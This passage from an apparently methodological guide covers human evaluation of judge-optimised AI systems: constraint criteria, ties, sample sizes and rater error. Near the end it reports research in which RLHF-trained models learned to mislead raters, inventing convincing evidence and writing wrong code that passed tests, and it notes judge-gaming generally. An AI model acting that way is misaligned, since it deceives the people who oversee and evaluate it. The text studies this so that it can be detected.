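These figures come from 19 and 12 agreements out of 30, and their 95% intervals overlap (roughly 46% to 78% and 25% to 58%). Only one person rated each pair, so a disagreement could reflect either the model's error or the rater's taste. The study also covers only creative writing, where tastes differ more than they would over a product description.

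A separate study in the same paper suggests that differences in taste explain much of the low agreement on quality. Three people rated 50 pairs of stories on five qualities, including craft and originality. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as kappa), was only between 0.04 and 0.23, so a judge could not agree closely with all of them.

### Deciding which output satisfies the constraints better

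The criterion is easy to apply to A and B because A meets every constraint. It is harder when both outputs miss something. Suppose output D leaves out the price, while output E is too long and uses the word "premium". There are three reasonable ways to compare them:

- **Counting:** D wins because it meets three constraints and E meets two.
- **Requiring all of them:** D and E both fail, so quality decides.
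- **Requiring dominance:** one output must meet every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Neither does, because only E gives the price and only D respects the length limit, so the constraints give no verdict.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well judges assess instruction-following, uses dominance to compare responses. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. People marked whether each response satisfied each constraint, except where a program could check it. Wen and colleagues rejected counting satisfied constraints because the response with the higher total may still fail a constraint that the other meets.

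They then removed pairs in which quality could confuse the comparison, either because the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality or because the response that followed the instruction less well was better written. They also removed pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint but one broke it less badly. After these checks, 71.2% of the pairs remained.

Removing these pairs makes sense for a benchmark of judges, which needs pairs with a clear right answer, but it would be a mistake in a test of a self-judged gain. A system that has learned to score well with its judge may write attractive text that breaks constraints, and the filter would remove exactly those cases, including the pair of A and B.

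*CSFlow* (2026) used a different filter in a study of image quality. Participants first marked individual pictures as correct or as failed because of large distortions or similar faults. Only pairs with two correct pictures went on to a question about quality, realism and aesthetics, which produced 393 judgements from 49 people. Filtering on constraints in this way would give a clean measure of quality among outputs that meet the constraints, but it would discard every pair in which only one system failed, and those pairs contain the evidence about instruction-following.

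The question should either count satisfied constraints or require all of them, depending on how the benchmark scores responses. A human test of UniCycle's hard score should require every constraint, as that score does. Counting is the better match for a benchmark that reports the share of constraints satisfied, but the count depends on how someone divides the instruction. For example, "Three bullets, with the price in the last one" could be two constraints or three.

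If raters mark each constraint for each output, testers can calculate the winner under all three rules and see whether the result changes. A checklist may also improve the verdicts. In Wen and colleagues' tests, model judges ranked responses more accurately when they marked listed constraints than when they compared whole responses without a list. For DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.40 with the list and 0.29 without it.

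#### Essential and minor constraints

Counting violations treats a missing price and a single use of the banned word "premium" as equally serious. A shop might consider the price essential and the banned word a matter of taste, but a company whose lawyers had banned the word would consider avoiding it essential. The tester can add a level to the criterion, so that raters compare outputs on essential constraints first, then minor ones, then quality. Someone who would use the outputs should sort the constraints into these two groups before seeing any outputs, because otherwise the sorting could favour one system.

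*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of how well text models think up pictures, left this weighing to the raters. They were given a checklist but told not to choose a winner simply by counting the items each side satisfied. This suits creative ideas, where checklist items may differ greatly in importance. In a test of constraints, it would let raters weight the items in their own way, and taste could decide the result again.

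#### Partial satisfaction

Descriptions of 81, 96 and 200 words all break an 80-word limit, but by different amounts. The simplest rule marks each constraint as met or missed, as ordinary code does. Singh and colleagues give half a point for partial satisfaction, which keeps more information but scores two half-met constraints the same as one met and one missed.

Yes-or-no marking treats all failures to meet a constraint as equal. If A had 81 words and B had 200, and both broke the length limit, B could still win on its livelier prose. A tester who finds this unacceptable can have raters compare the size of the misses before they compare quality. This works for lengths and object counts, which have a natural scale, but less well for a constraint such as "formal tone". Either way, raters need the rule in writing before they begin.

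#### When to allow a tie

The first step of the criterion must let raters call the outputs equal on constraints, because they compare quality only when constraints are tied. Such ties are common. In Ye and colleagues' study, raters called between 19% and 37% of comparisons a tie on consistency, depending on the rival system. The form should have separate tie options for pairs in which both outputs satisfy every constraint and pairs in which both miss at least one. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), whose raters judged only how well pictures matched a description, used a single tie option for pictures that were "similarly valid or similarly invalid". A single option is enough to find a winner, but it doesn't show whether two systems are equally good or equally bad.

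When comparing quality, raters can use a tie to avoid a difficult choice. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual raters declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Raters who declared ties more often agreed less with the group, although this does not prove that the ties caused the disagreement. The guidelines in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* allow a tie only if neither side has an advantage that the rater can explain.

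Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, made raters choose and report their confidence, from 0 for a guess to 2 for certain. This would suit the quality step because it records close calls without letting raters avoid a choice. It would not suit the constraint step, where two outputs can meet the constraints equally well and a forced choice would record a style preference as a constraint verdict.

### Reporting constraint wins and style wins separately

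Now suppose the tester compares A with output C, which is lively, has 78 words and meets all four constraints. A and C are equal on constraints, so C wins on quality. C would probably win under the other three forms too. Under the constraints-first criterion, A beats B because of a constraint, and C beats A because of style. If the tester reports only the total number of wins, readers can't tell these two kinds of win apart.

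The table shows two invented systems, each compared with its older version on 100 pairs.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Won on constraints | 30 | 10 |
| Lost on constraints | 10 | 10 |
| Equal on constraints, won on quality | 30 | 50 |
| Equal on constraints, lost on quality | 30 | 30 |
| Total wins | 60 | 60 |

Both win 60% of their comparisons, but only System 1 has become better at following instructions. System 2 has become more attractive.

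Ye and colleagues' results show how large this effect could be. StruPO led Promptist by 9 points on consistency, with ties in 37% of comparisons. Suppose raters had used looks to break those ties, and had preferred StruPO's looks as often in the tied pairs as they did overall. StruPO would then have won about 56% of comparisons and lost 36%, and looks alone would have widened its lead from 9 points to 20.

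The problem gets worse as systems improve. If two systems each satisfy every constraint on 90% of prompts, and their failures are independent, they will tie on 82% of pairs under the all-or-nothing rule. Quality would then decide those pairs, even though the test is supposed to be about constraints.

#### FOCUS: a constraints-first question in use

In *FOCUS*, Bill, Simsar and Hofmann (2025) used a question of this kind to test a method for generating images of several subjects without mixing them up. The method can steer an image model during generation or fine-tune it beforehand. They compared it with the unmodified model and three earlier methods on 150 prompts, each with two to four subjects, such as a black bear and a brown bear.

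Fifty participants each made 40 choices, for 2,000 in total. For each choice, they saw a prompt and two pictures made from it, and answered the question "Which image renders all subjects of the prompt correctly?" If both pictures did equally well, they were to choose the one they preferred visually. The table gives the share of comparisons that each system won against the other four.

| Image model and method | Unmodified model | FOCUS |
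|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, steering | 45% | 58% |
| FLUX.1, steering | 46% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, fine-tuning | 39% | 57% |
| FLUX.1, fine-tuning | 51% | 54% |

FOCUS had the highest win rate in every row, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. If each system appeared equally often, each percentage comes from about 200 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 54% is not clearly above half. FOCUS came first in only two of the four rows on Elo ratings, which account for the strength of each opponent. According to the main text, FOCUS had the top Elo rating for both steered models, but in the paper's own results an earlier method had a higher rating on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

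Bill and colleagues do not report how many choices participants based on subjects and how many on visual preference. A rough estimate can be made from an automatic object detector, which found every subject in 69% of the pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in 74% of those from the steered version. If failures were independent, both pictures would contain every subject in about half of the pairs, and participants would have had to choose between those by visual preference. The true share could be higher, because both systems tend to fail on the same hard prompts, or lower, because the detector ignores wrong colours and wrong numbers of subjects. Part of FOCUS's lead may therefore come from pictures that people liked more.

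The question also leaves a gap. It does not tell participants what to do when neither picture renders all the subjects correctly but one gets closer. Some would choose the closer one, and others would choose by looks. A tester can close this gap and record the reason for each win by asking two questions, with the constraints listed beside the outputs:

1. Which output satisfies more of the listed requirements? (A; B; equal, both satisfy all; equal, both miss the same number)
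2. If they are equal: which output is better written, or better looking?

This version uses counting. For the all-or-nothing rule, the first question would be which outputs satisfy every requirement. In both versions, the answer to the first question shows whether constraints or quality decided the comparison.

### The objection that users value more than constraints

Under the constraints-first criterion, A ranks above B even if every customer would rather read B. A description that invents a product feature would also win if it met all four constraints and its rival missed one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that factual correctness and avoiding toxic content also matter, although LLMBar does not test them. The concern is realistic, since the trained model in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiment met more of the listed criteria while its answers became less accurate.

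The objection is right about claims that a system has become better in general, for which it is more suitable to ask which response is better overall. But if a developer claims that a system follows instructions better, a preference for B does not support the claim, because B did not follow the instruction. If factual accuracy matters to the system's users, the tester can add a requirement such as "makes no false claim about the product". The tester should report results for added requirements separately, since they were not in the original instruction.

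The criterion can also hide a loss of quality. If raters judge quality only when two responses do equally well on the constraints, nobody judges the prose in the pairs that the new system wins on constraints. The system could have learned to meet word limits by writing dull, clipped sentences, and the result would show only the improvement. Asking about quality on every pair, as Ye and colleagues did, reveals such a loss, and the tester can still apply the constraints-first rule afterwards by combining the two answers. This requires an extra judgement on each pair that differs on constraints. Raters may also let their first answer influence the second, so it is safer to ask different people about quality.

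"Quality" also needs a definition, even as a tie-breaker. Among 180 pairs of stories that met the same share of their requirements, Singh and colleagues' model judges scored the stories written from a complete instruction 0.24 points higher for structure on a five-point scale, but 0.36 points lower for originality. A rater who values a well-built plot and one who values surprise could therefore break the same tie in opposite directions. For the product description, the tester might define quality as how clearly the text explains the product, or how likely it is to persuade someone to buy.

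## Choosing pairs and raters, and computing the result

Even with a good question, a test can give a misleading result if the tester picks favourable prompts or counts 500 ratings of ten pairs as 500 independent data points.

### Before anyone rates anything

The tester first writes down the hypothesis, for example that raters will choose the new system in more than half of the pairs where the constraints decide which response is better. In the same document, the tester sets the number of pairs, the rule for comparing constraints, how to treat ties and when to exclude a rater.

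Leaving these choices open makes a false positive more likely. If a tester tries five independent analyses on two equally good systems, at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level about 23% of the time. Checking the results every evening and stopping once they become significant has a similar effect.

### Prompts and outputs

The tester draws the prompts at random from those that the loop never used. Choosing the prompts on which the judge's scores rose most, where the outputs differ most, would make the sample unrepresentative of the benchmark, because the judge's errors also favour the new system most on those prompts. To include more prompts of a rare kind, such as those with ten constraints, the tester can draw extra ones and weight the results back to the benchmark's proportions.

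Each system then produces one output per prompt under the same conditions, with no second attempts to replace poor outputs. The settings should match those users will get. Developers sometimes lower a model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, to make results less noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested. It can also add noise. In his example of a true-or-false test, a temperature of zero triples the smallest variance a tester could achieve.

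Extra outputs for the same prompt help less than extra prompts. In another of Miller's examples, a second answer to every question cuts the score's variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it.

Equal conditions are harder to define when the new system lets a judge pick the best of eight candidates. To test the judge's choice, the tester can compare the chosen candidate with a random one from the same eight. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a shared pool like this to test a method that accounts for disagreement between people when choosing an answer. Every method chose from the same candidates, so only the selection rule could make a difference. Raters whose verdicts helped choose the new system are part of the loop, like an in-loop judge. When human ratings guided the selection in *DARC*, a separate group of people rated the results.

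### Hiding the source and randomising sides

Raters should not know which system wrote which output, or which one the tester hopes will win. The tester removes system names, file names and visible watermarks, and shows both outputs in the same typeface or at the same image size. The tester does not otherwise edit the outputs, because tidying them could fix or cause a violation of a constraint such as "use three bullets". Raters may still recognise a system's style, so the tester can ask them at the end to guess which outputs came from the new system. If they guess well, the blinding has partly failed.

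The new system's output appears on the left for a random half of the pairs, chosen separately for each rater. Otherwise, any habit of choosing the left-hand output would bias the result for or against the new system.

The in-loop judge needs the same protection, and it can judge every pair in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical method for combining human and model verdicts, uses both orders to separate the judge's preference for a position, which pushes the two verdicts in opposite directions, from the difference in quality, which pushes them the same way. One verdict per order may still not be enough, because a judge can give different answers to the same question. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge's probability of choosing a given answer lay between 20% and 80% on 43% of pairs.

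### How many raters per pair

With three raters per pair, the majority verdict counts, and a pair with no majority counts as a tie. If each rater identifies the better output 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Those extra ratings might be more useful on new pairs. If the new system is really better in 60% of decided pairs, single raters with 80% accuracy will choose it in 56%, because their errors pull the result towards an even split. Majorities of three will choose it in about 58%. The tester needs about 540 ratings to reliably detect the difference from 50% with one rater per pair, but about 930 with three raters per pair (on 310 pairs). If new prompts cost little and the only aim is to find out which system is better, one rater per pair is cheaper.

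Having several raters judge each pair is more useful for measuring the gap between the judge's results and people's. In this example, using one rater per pair would understate the new system's win rate among people by 4 points, so the judge would seem to inflate the win rate by 4 points more than it does. The tester also couldn't measure how often people agree with each other.

*EuroExec* (2026), a study in which experts assessed models on business decisions, warns that different evaluators would produce different numbers, and that the original experts may not be available when a newer model appears. The tester should therefore have the same people compare the old and new outputs in one study, rather than compare new ratings with those from an earlier study.

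### Trick pairs and agreement

Some raters will hurry, and others will forget the constraints and choose the more attractive output. Trick pairs, which have a known answer, can catch both. For an instruction with an 80-word limit, the tester might pair a dull 75-word text with a lively 140-word text that is otherwise just as compliant. Code can count the words, so the right answer does not depend on the tester's opinion.

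The tester mixes the trick pairs in with the others and leaves them out of the result. With ten trick pairs and a pass mark of eight, a rater who guesses at random will pass about 5% of the time. The tester sets the pass mark in advance and applies it without looking at which system the rater favoured.

For constraints and quality separately, the report should give the share of pairs on which raters agreed and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha. If agreement on constraints is close to chance, a 50% win rate may mean only that raters could not apply the question.

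### The decided-pair win rate and ties

The main result is the decided-pair win rate, the share of comparisons won by the new system once ties are left out:

decided-pair win rate = wins ÷ (wins + losses)

The other common method counts each tie as half a win:

win rate with half-wins = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

Zou and colleagues' results show how far apart the two can be. They divided their prompts into five groups by how much raters disagreed about the baseline's answer. In the group with the most disagreement, their method won 51 comparisons, tied 45 and lost 4. That is a win rate of 93% without the ties and 73.5% with half-wins. In the group with the least disagreement, it won 11, tied 80 and lost 9, which gives 55% and 51%. (Many of the ties may have arisen because both methods picked the same answer from the shared pool.)

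The decided-pair rate shows which system is better when they differ, and the half-win rate also reflects how often they differ. A high decided-pair rate can come from very few pairs, such as the 20 behind the 55%, while a half-win rate can stay close to 50% even when one system wins nearly every decided pair. The tester should choose one rate as the main result beforehand and publish the counts of wins, ties and losses so readers can calculate the other.

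Under the constraints-first criterion, "decided" can mean decided by constraints alone or decided by either constraints or quality. The calculations below use constraints alone.

### Why intervals go over prompts

If 50 people each rate the same ten pairs, the tester has 500 ratings, and an ordinary formula would give a 95% interval of about ±4 points. That interval doesn't account for the possibility that the ten prompts happen to suit the new system, and adding raters would not reveal this.

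The loss of information depends on how strongly ratings of the same pair go together. If each pair has m ratings with a correlation of r between them, then:

effective number of ratings = total ratings ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 50 ratings per pair and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 ratings carry as much information as about 20 independent ones, so the interval is about ±22 points.

Miller measured the same effect on ordinary benchmarks that ask several questions about one text or translate one question into several languages. Treating related questions as a group made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and about three times as large on another.

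The simplest remedy is to reduce each pair to one verdict and calculate the interval from those verdicts. A tester who wants to keep the individual ratings can use the bootstrap, which involves drawing prompts at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping all the ratings of each prompt together, and recalculating the win rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval. If several prompts come from one template, the tester draws whole templates instead. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates paired and grouped intervals of this kind.

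A confidence interval computed over prompts accounts for chance variation in which prompts were sampled, but not in which raters were chosen. If only three people rate every pair, the result may depend on their habits. A larger pool of raters, each rating a different part of the sample, makes this less likely.

### How many pairs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. By convention, testers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. If the true decided-pair win rate is p, the number of decided pairs they need is:

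n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The 0.5 inside the first term is the standard deviation of a single verdict when the systems are equal, and √(p(1 − p)) is its standard deviation when the new system's true win rate is p.

The formula gives about 194 decided pairs for a win rate of 60% and about 783 for 55%. Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of decided pairs needed.

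These numbers leave out ties. If constraints decide 40% of pairs, the tester needs about 485 pairs to obtain 194 decided ones, and about 1,960 to obtain 783. Strong systems tie more often, and at the 82% tie rate in the earlier example, even the smaller test would need nearly 1,100 pairs. A pilot of 50 pairs gives a rough estimate of the tie rate before the tester decides how many pairs to use.

Miller's own formula applies to differences in average scores. In his example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 970 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

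### A worked case

In this invented example, raters compare an old and a new system on 300 random prompts. They decide 120 of the pairs based on constraints, and choose the new system in 72 of those. The win rate is therefore 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 120), or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 51% to 69%.

The in-loop judge answers the same question about the same 120 pairs and chooses the new system in 90, or 75%:

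| | Judge chose new | Judge chose old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters chose new | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Raters chose old | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Total | 90 | 30 | 120 |

The judge–human gap is 75 − 60 = 15 points. It depends only on the 30 disagreements. In 24 of them the judge favoured the new system, in 6 it favoured the old one, and (24 − 6) ÷ 120 is 15%. The formula given earlier for the standard error of a gain also works for the gap, with the share of disagreements (25%) as q and the gap as g:

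√((0.25 − 0.15²) ÷ 120) = 4.4 points

This gives an interval of about 6.5 to 23.5 points. Treating the judge's and the human verdicts as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, about 3 to 27 points, because it would ignore that both cover the same pairs.

#### What the case establishes

The new system follows these instructions better than the old one, but the evidence is not strong because the interval only just excludes 50%. The judge also exaggerates the new system's advantage. It nearly always agreed with raters who preferred the new system, but when raters preferred the old one, the judge chose the new system half the time.

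The agreement rate would not have shown this. The judge and the raters agreed on 75% of the pairs, and they would have agreed just as often if the 30 disagreements had split 15 to 15 and the gap had been zero.

The new system wins 72 pairs and loses 48, so its net lead is 24 pairs, or 8% of the 300 prompts. The 60% win rate is its share of the 120 pairs with a winner, not of all 300. If raters used the all-or-nothing rule, the share of prompts on which every constraint is satisfied also rose by 8 points, with an interval of about 1 to 15 points.

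The case also shows why the tester should not choose only prompts on which the judge preferred the new system. Raters chose the new system in 66 of those 90 pairs, or 73%, while the judge chose it in all of them. Both the raters' 73% and the 27-point gap between raters and judge would have been too high.

#### What it leaves open

A gap of 15 points does not prove that optimisation caused it, because the judge may always have been biased towards something in the new system's style. The tester can investigate by giving the same pairs to an outside judge. If its verdicts are close to the human ones, the gap comes from something particular to the in-loop judge. The tester could also measure the gap for a system improved without the judge. A similar gap there would suggest a general weakness in the judge rather than an effect of the loop.

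The case also leaves out the 180 pairs that raters called equal on constraints. If the judge decided that the new system followed the constraints better in many of those pairs, the system's benchmark score is more inflated than the 15 points suggest. The tester can include these pairs by scoring every pair 1, ½ or 0 for a win, tie or loss by the new system, once using the judge's verdicts and once using the raters', then comparing the two averages.

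Finally, the gap measures a difference between the judge and these raters, who can be wrong too.

### Reading the judge and human results together

In the table, a system "wins" if its win rate is above 50% and the interval excludes 50%.

| Judge's result | Raters' result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| New system wins | New system wins, gap close to zero | The gain is real, and the judge measures it about right. |
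| New system wins | New system wins, gap clearly positive | The gain is real but smaller than the judge's score suggests. |
| New system wins | No clear winner | The raters have not confirmed the gain. The widths of both intervals show what remains possible. |
| New system wins | Old system wins | The outputs follow instructions less well, and the judge's gain is false. |
| No clear winner | New system wins | The judge may be missing a real improvement. |
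| No clear winner | No clear winner | There is no evidence of a change, but a small test could have missed one. |

Testers are most likely to misread the third row. Suppose constraints decide only 40 pairs and raters choose the new system in 24. The win rate is again 60%, but the interval runs from 45% to 75%, which includes both an even split and the judge's 75%. A test of this size would miss a true win rate of 60% about three times in four, so not finding a gain does not prove that the gain is an artefact of the judge.

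To show a gap between the judge and the raters, the tester also has to calculate an interval for the gap itself. It isn't enough that the judge's result is significant and the raters' is not. On 120 pairs, a judge's win rate of 66% is clearly significant and a human win rate of 58% just misses the threshold, but the difference between them may be due to chance.

To show that a gain is negligible, the tester has to state in advance the smallest gain that would matter, then collect enough pairs to rule out a gain that large. If win rates below 55% would not matter, the upper end of the interval has to fall below 55%. Even if raters split evenly, that takes about 385 decided pairs.

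### Correcting many judge verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human verdicts with many cheaper ones from the judge. People label a random subset of the pairs, the judge labels all of them, and the tester uses the subset to estimate how far the judge's average is off:

corrected win rate = judge's average on the unlabelled pairs − (judge's average − human average on the labelled pairs)

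The part in brackets is the judge–human gap. The correction doesn't require knowing why the judge errs, but the labelled pairs must be a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the corrected estimate is then right on average, however poor the judge is.

Nobody knows which of the unlabelled pairs people would call ties, so the tester scores every pair as 1, ½ or 0, counting a tie as ½. In the worked case, the human average on the 300 pairs is 54%. Suppose the judge also called the other 180 pairs ties. Its average is then 60%, which is 6 points above the human average. If the judge averages 62% on 3,000 further pairs, the corrected figure is 62 − 6 = 56%.

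The 3,000 extra verdicts have not made the estimate more precise. Its interval is about ±3.7 points, compared with ±3.5 for the 300 human verdicts alone, because the judge's disagreements with people add more noise than its extra verdicts remove. The usual solution is a weighted average of the corrected figure and the human-only figure. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and here the corrected figure gets about 46%. The weighted average is about 55%, with an interval of ±3.1 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 380 pairs.

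#### Correcting by acceptance rates

The formula given earlier for calculating accuracy from a judge's pass rate and its two acceptance rates is an older method called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used human labels for 10% of the data to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on chatbot comparisons, and the correction reduced the bias for all six models. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives more precise results than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

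With the older method, testers may also be tempted to measure the acceptance rates once and reuse them for other systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this is risky. He measures a judge's quality as its true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

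Optimisation against a judge can produce this kind of difference between the old and new systems, so a tester who corrects each system's score separately needs human labels for both. Human labels on old–new pairs avoid the problem because each label compares the two systems directly, but the tester cannot reuse them for the next version.

### The limit on the saving

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many human labels a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, then even with unlimited judge verdicts:

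increase in the effective number of human labels ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

They prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit when verdicts are yes-or-no and people label a random sample. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the evaluated system succeeds, using the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

A model that judges its own outputs is likely to be in this position when spotting a broken constraint is about as hard as avoiding it. Suppose a model satisfies 90% of constraints and, as judge, passes 92% of the satisfied ones and 40% of the broken ones. It is right 88.8% of the time, but its verdicts have a correlation of only 0.46 with the correct ones, so the limit is 1.27. Even with unlimited self-judgements, 300 human labels would give at most the precision of about 380 human labels alone.

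High agreement can be worth so little because a judge can reach most of it without skill. Here, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time, but its verdicts would not show which constraints the model had broken. In the extreme case, a model that marks its answers against its own answer key passes all of them, and its verdicts do not reduce the number of human labels needed.

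The twofold rule doesn't apply to the worked case, because the judge agreed with raters on 75% of the decided pairs and the new system won only 60%. But the correlation across all 300 pairs is about 0.49, which limits the increase to a factor of at most 1.31. Dorner and colleagues found similar limits in practice. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the possible increase was less than twofold for every model. On a multiple-choice test, it was more than twofold only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

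A better judge allows a larger increase. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the maximum increase is fourfold instead of twofold. This is another reason to use a strong outside judge for the large set of verdicts, particularly for constraints that are easier to check than to satisfy.

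## Where human raters misjudge constraints

The judge–human gap fairly measures a judge's errors only if the raters are right. Suppose an instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The second sentence contains four e's, but a rater reading for meaning could easily miss them.

### Missed violations

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges assess single constraints. It has 141 instructions with 653 constraints, and people judged whether one answer met each constraint, using the labels "yes", "partial" and "no". To measure consistency, three annotators independently labelled the same tenth of the instructions. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (which handles more than two raters) of 0.88. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was 0.81, 0.89 and 0.93.

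Across the whole benchmark, 85% of the labels are "yes", so two annotators would agree on about 73% by chance. If the shared tenth had the same mix, a kappa of 0.88 means that two annotators gave the same label about 97% of the time. The shared tenth is only about 65 constraints, so each pair of annotators probably disagreed on one to three, which makes the kappa a rough estimate.

#### The best result a comparison can reach

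Even when two annotators agree on 97% of single constraints, well over 3% of comparisons can contain a labeling error. Comparing two outputs with five constraints each takes ten labels. If each annotator independently gets 1.7% of labels wrong, they will agree on about 97% of labels, but each will get all ten right in only 84% of comparisons.

Suppose that two systems satisfy the same number of constraints in 80% of pairs, and that the new system satisfies one more in the other 20%. Its true win rate, excluding ties, is 100%. A single rater who counts satisfied constraints would misjudge about 15% of the true ties, scoring half of those as wins and half as losses. The measured win rate, again excluding ties, would be about 80%.

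In this example, taking the majority vote of three raters on each constraint would raise the highest measurable win rate from 80% to about 98%, but only if the raters make errors independently. If all three overlook a violation, agreement statistics cannot reveal it. Lee and colleagues also note that some constraints have several reasonable readings, and that "partial" is hard to distinguish from "yes" and "no" in borderline cases.

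The annotators had a list of the constraints, judged each one separately, and were told not to reward fluent writing. A rater who chooses between two long outputs without a list has to find the constraints, remember them, and check both outputs against them, and will probably miss more.

#### Checklists, counts and quotations

A checklist gives raters the same conditions, but it takes many more judgements. At the benchmark's average of 4.6 constraints per instruction, comparing 300 pairs would take about 2,800 labels from one rater, or about 8,300 in total from three.

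Code can reduce this work by showing raters the word count or highlighting every "e". The tester should show these results in the same form for both outputs and let raters report any that look wrong. For pictures, a model's count of the frogs could influence the raters, so it is safer to have them click on each frog and let the program count the clicks.

For constraints on content, a rater can copy the words that satisfy or break the constraint. If the instruction requires a price, the rater copies the price, and code checks that it appears in the output. Copying the words makes it harder to tick every box without reading, but it takes longer and works less well for constraints such as "formal tone", which depend on the whole text.

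### Persuasive presentation

Raters can also read carefully and still believe something false because the output states it well. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by changing the tone of model outputs. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some under a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, which also included versions with an ordinary tone and versions in simpler or more complex language. The researchers carefully checked 300 of these themselves.

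| Tone of the output | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, and they ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. The researchers' own ranking is uncertain because they checked only about 60 outputs per tone and knew what the experiment was testing. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two outputs. But the crowdworkers' failure to find errors in authoritative text is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

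Lack of time may explain part of the raters' misjudgments. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they were supposed to check both outputs for seven kinds of error and look up facts online.

Tone had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers reported breaches of formatting or length requirements. This is some evidence that tone distorts judgments of constraints less than judgments of facts, although few of the tasks seem to have had strict limits. With an ordinary tone, crowdworkers reported such breaches in 3.2% of outputs, while the researchers found none in their sample, so raters can report violations that don't exist as well as miss real ones.

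#### A general impression affects separate checks

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an output that the model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these outputs as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. Raters seem to have let a poor opinion of the output affect their other answers.

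The same could happen with constraints if a rater likes one output better and checks it less strictly. A tester can reduce the risk by having raters mark one constraint across all outputs before moving to the next. The experiment also found an effect in the other direction, where raters who had checked a list of errors gave overall quality scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list. This is another reason to have different people check constraints and rate quality.

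#### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimisation itself can make outputs harder for people to judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually using a cheaper substitute for their ratings.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

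The false acceptance rates in the table are for the human raters, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | False acceptance before | After | Change in outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
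| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics in quotation marks, which a rater cited as a reason for agreeing. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the raters' tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

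The reading task was probably too hard for its time limit. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens. Even before training, raters misjudged 41% to 43% of the outputs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The answer key also came from people, but three to five of them judged each question, with no time limit. The experiment therefore supports keeping human raters and giving them more time.

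#### A challenge to the training results

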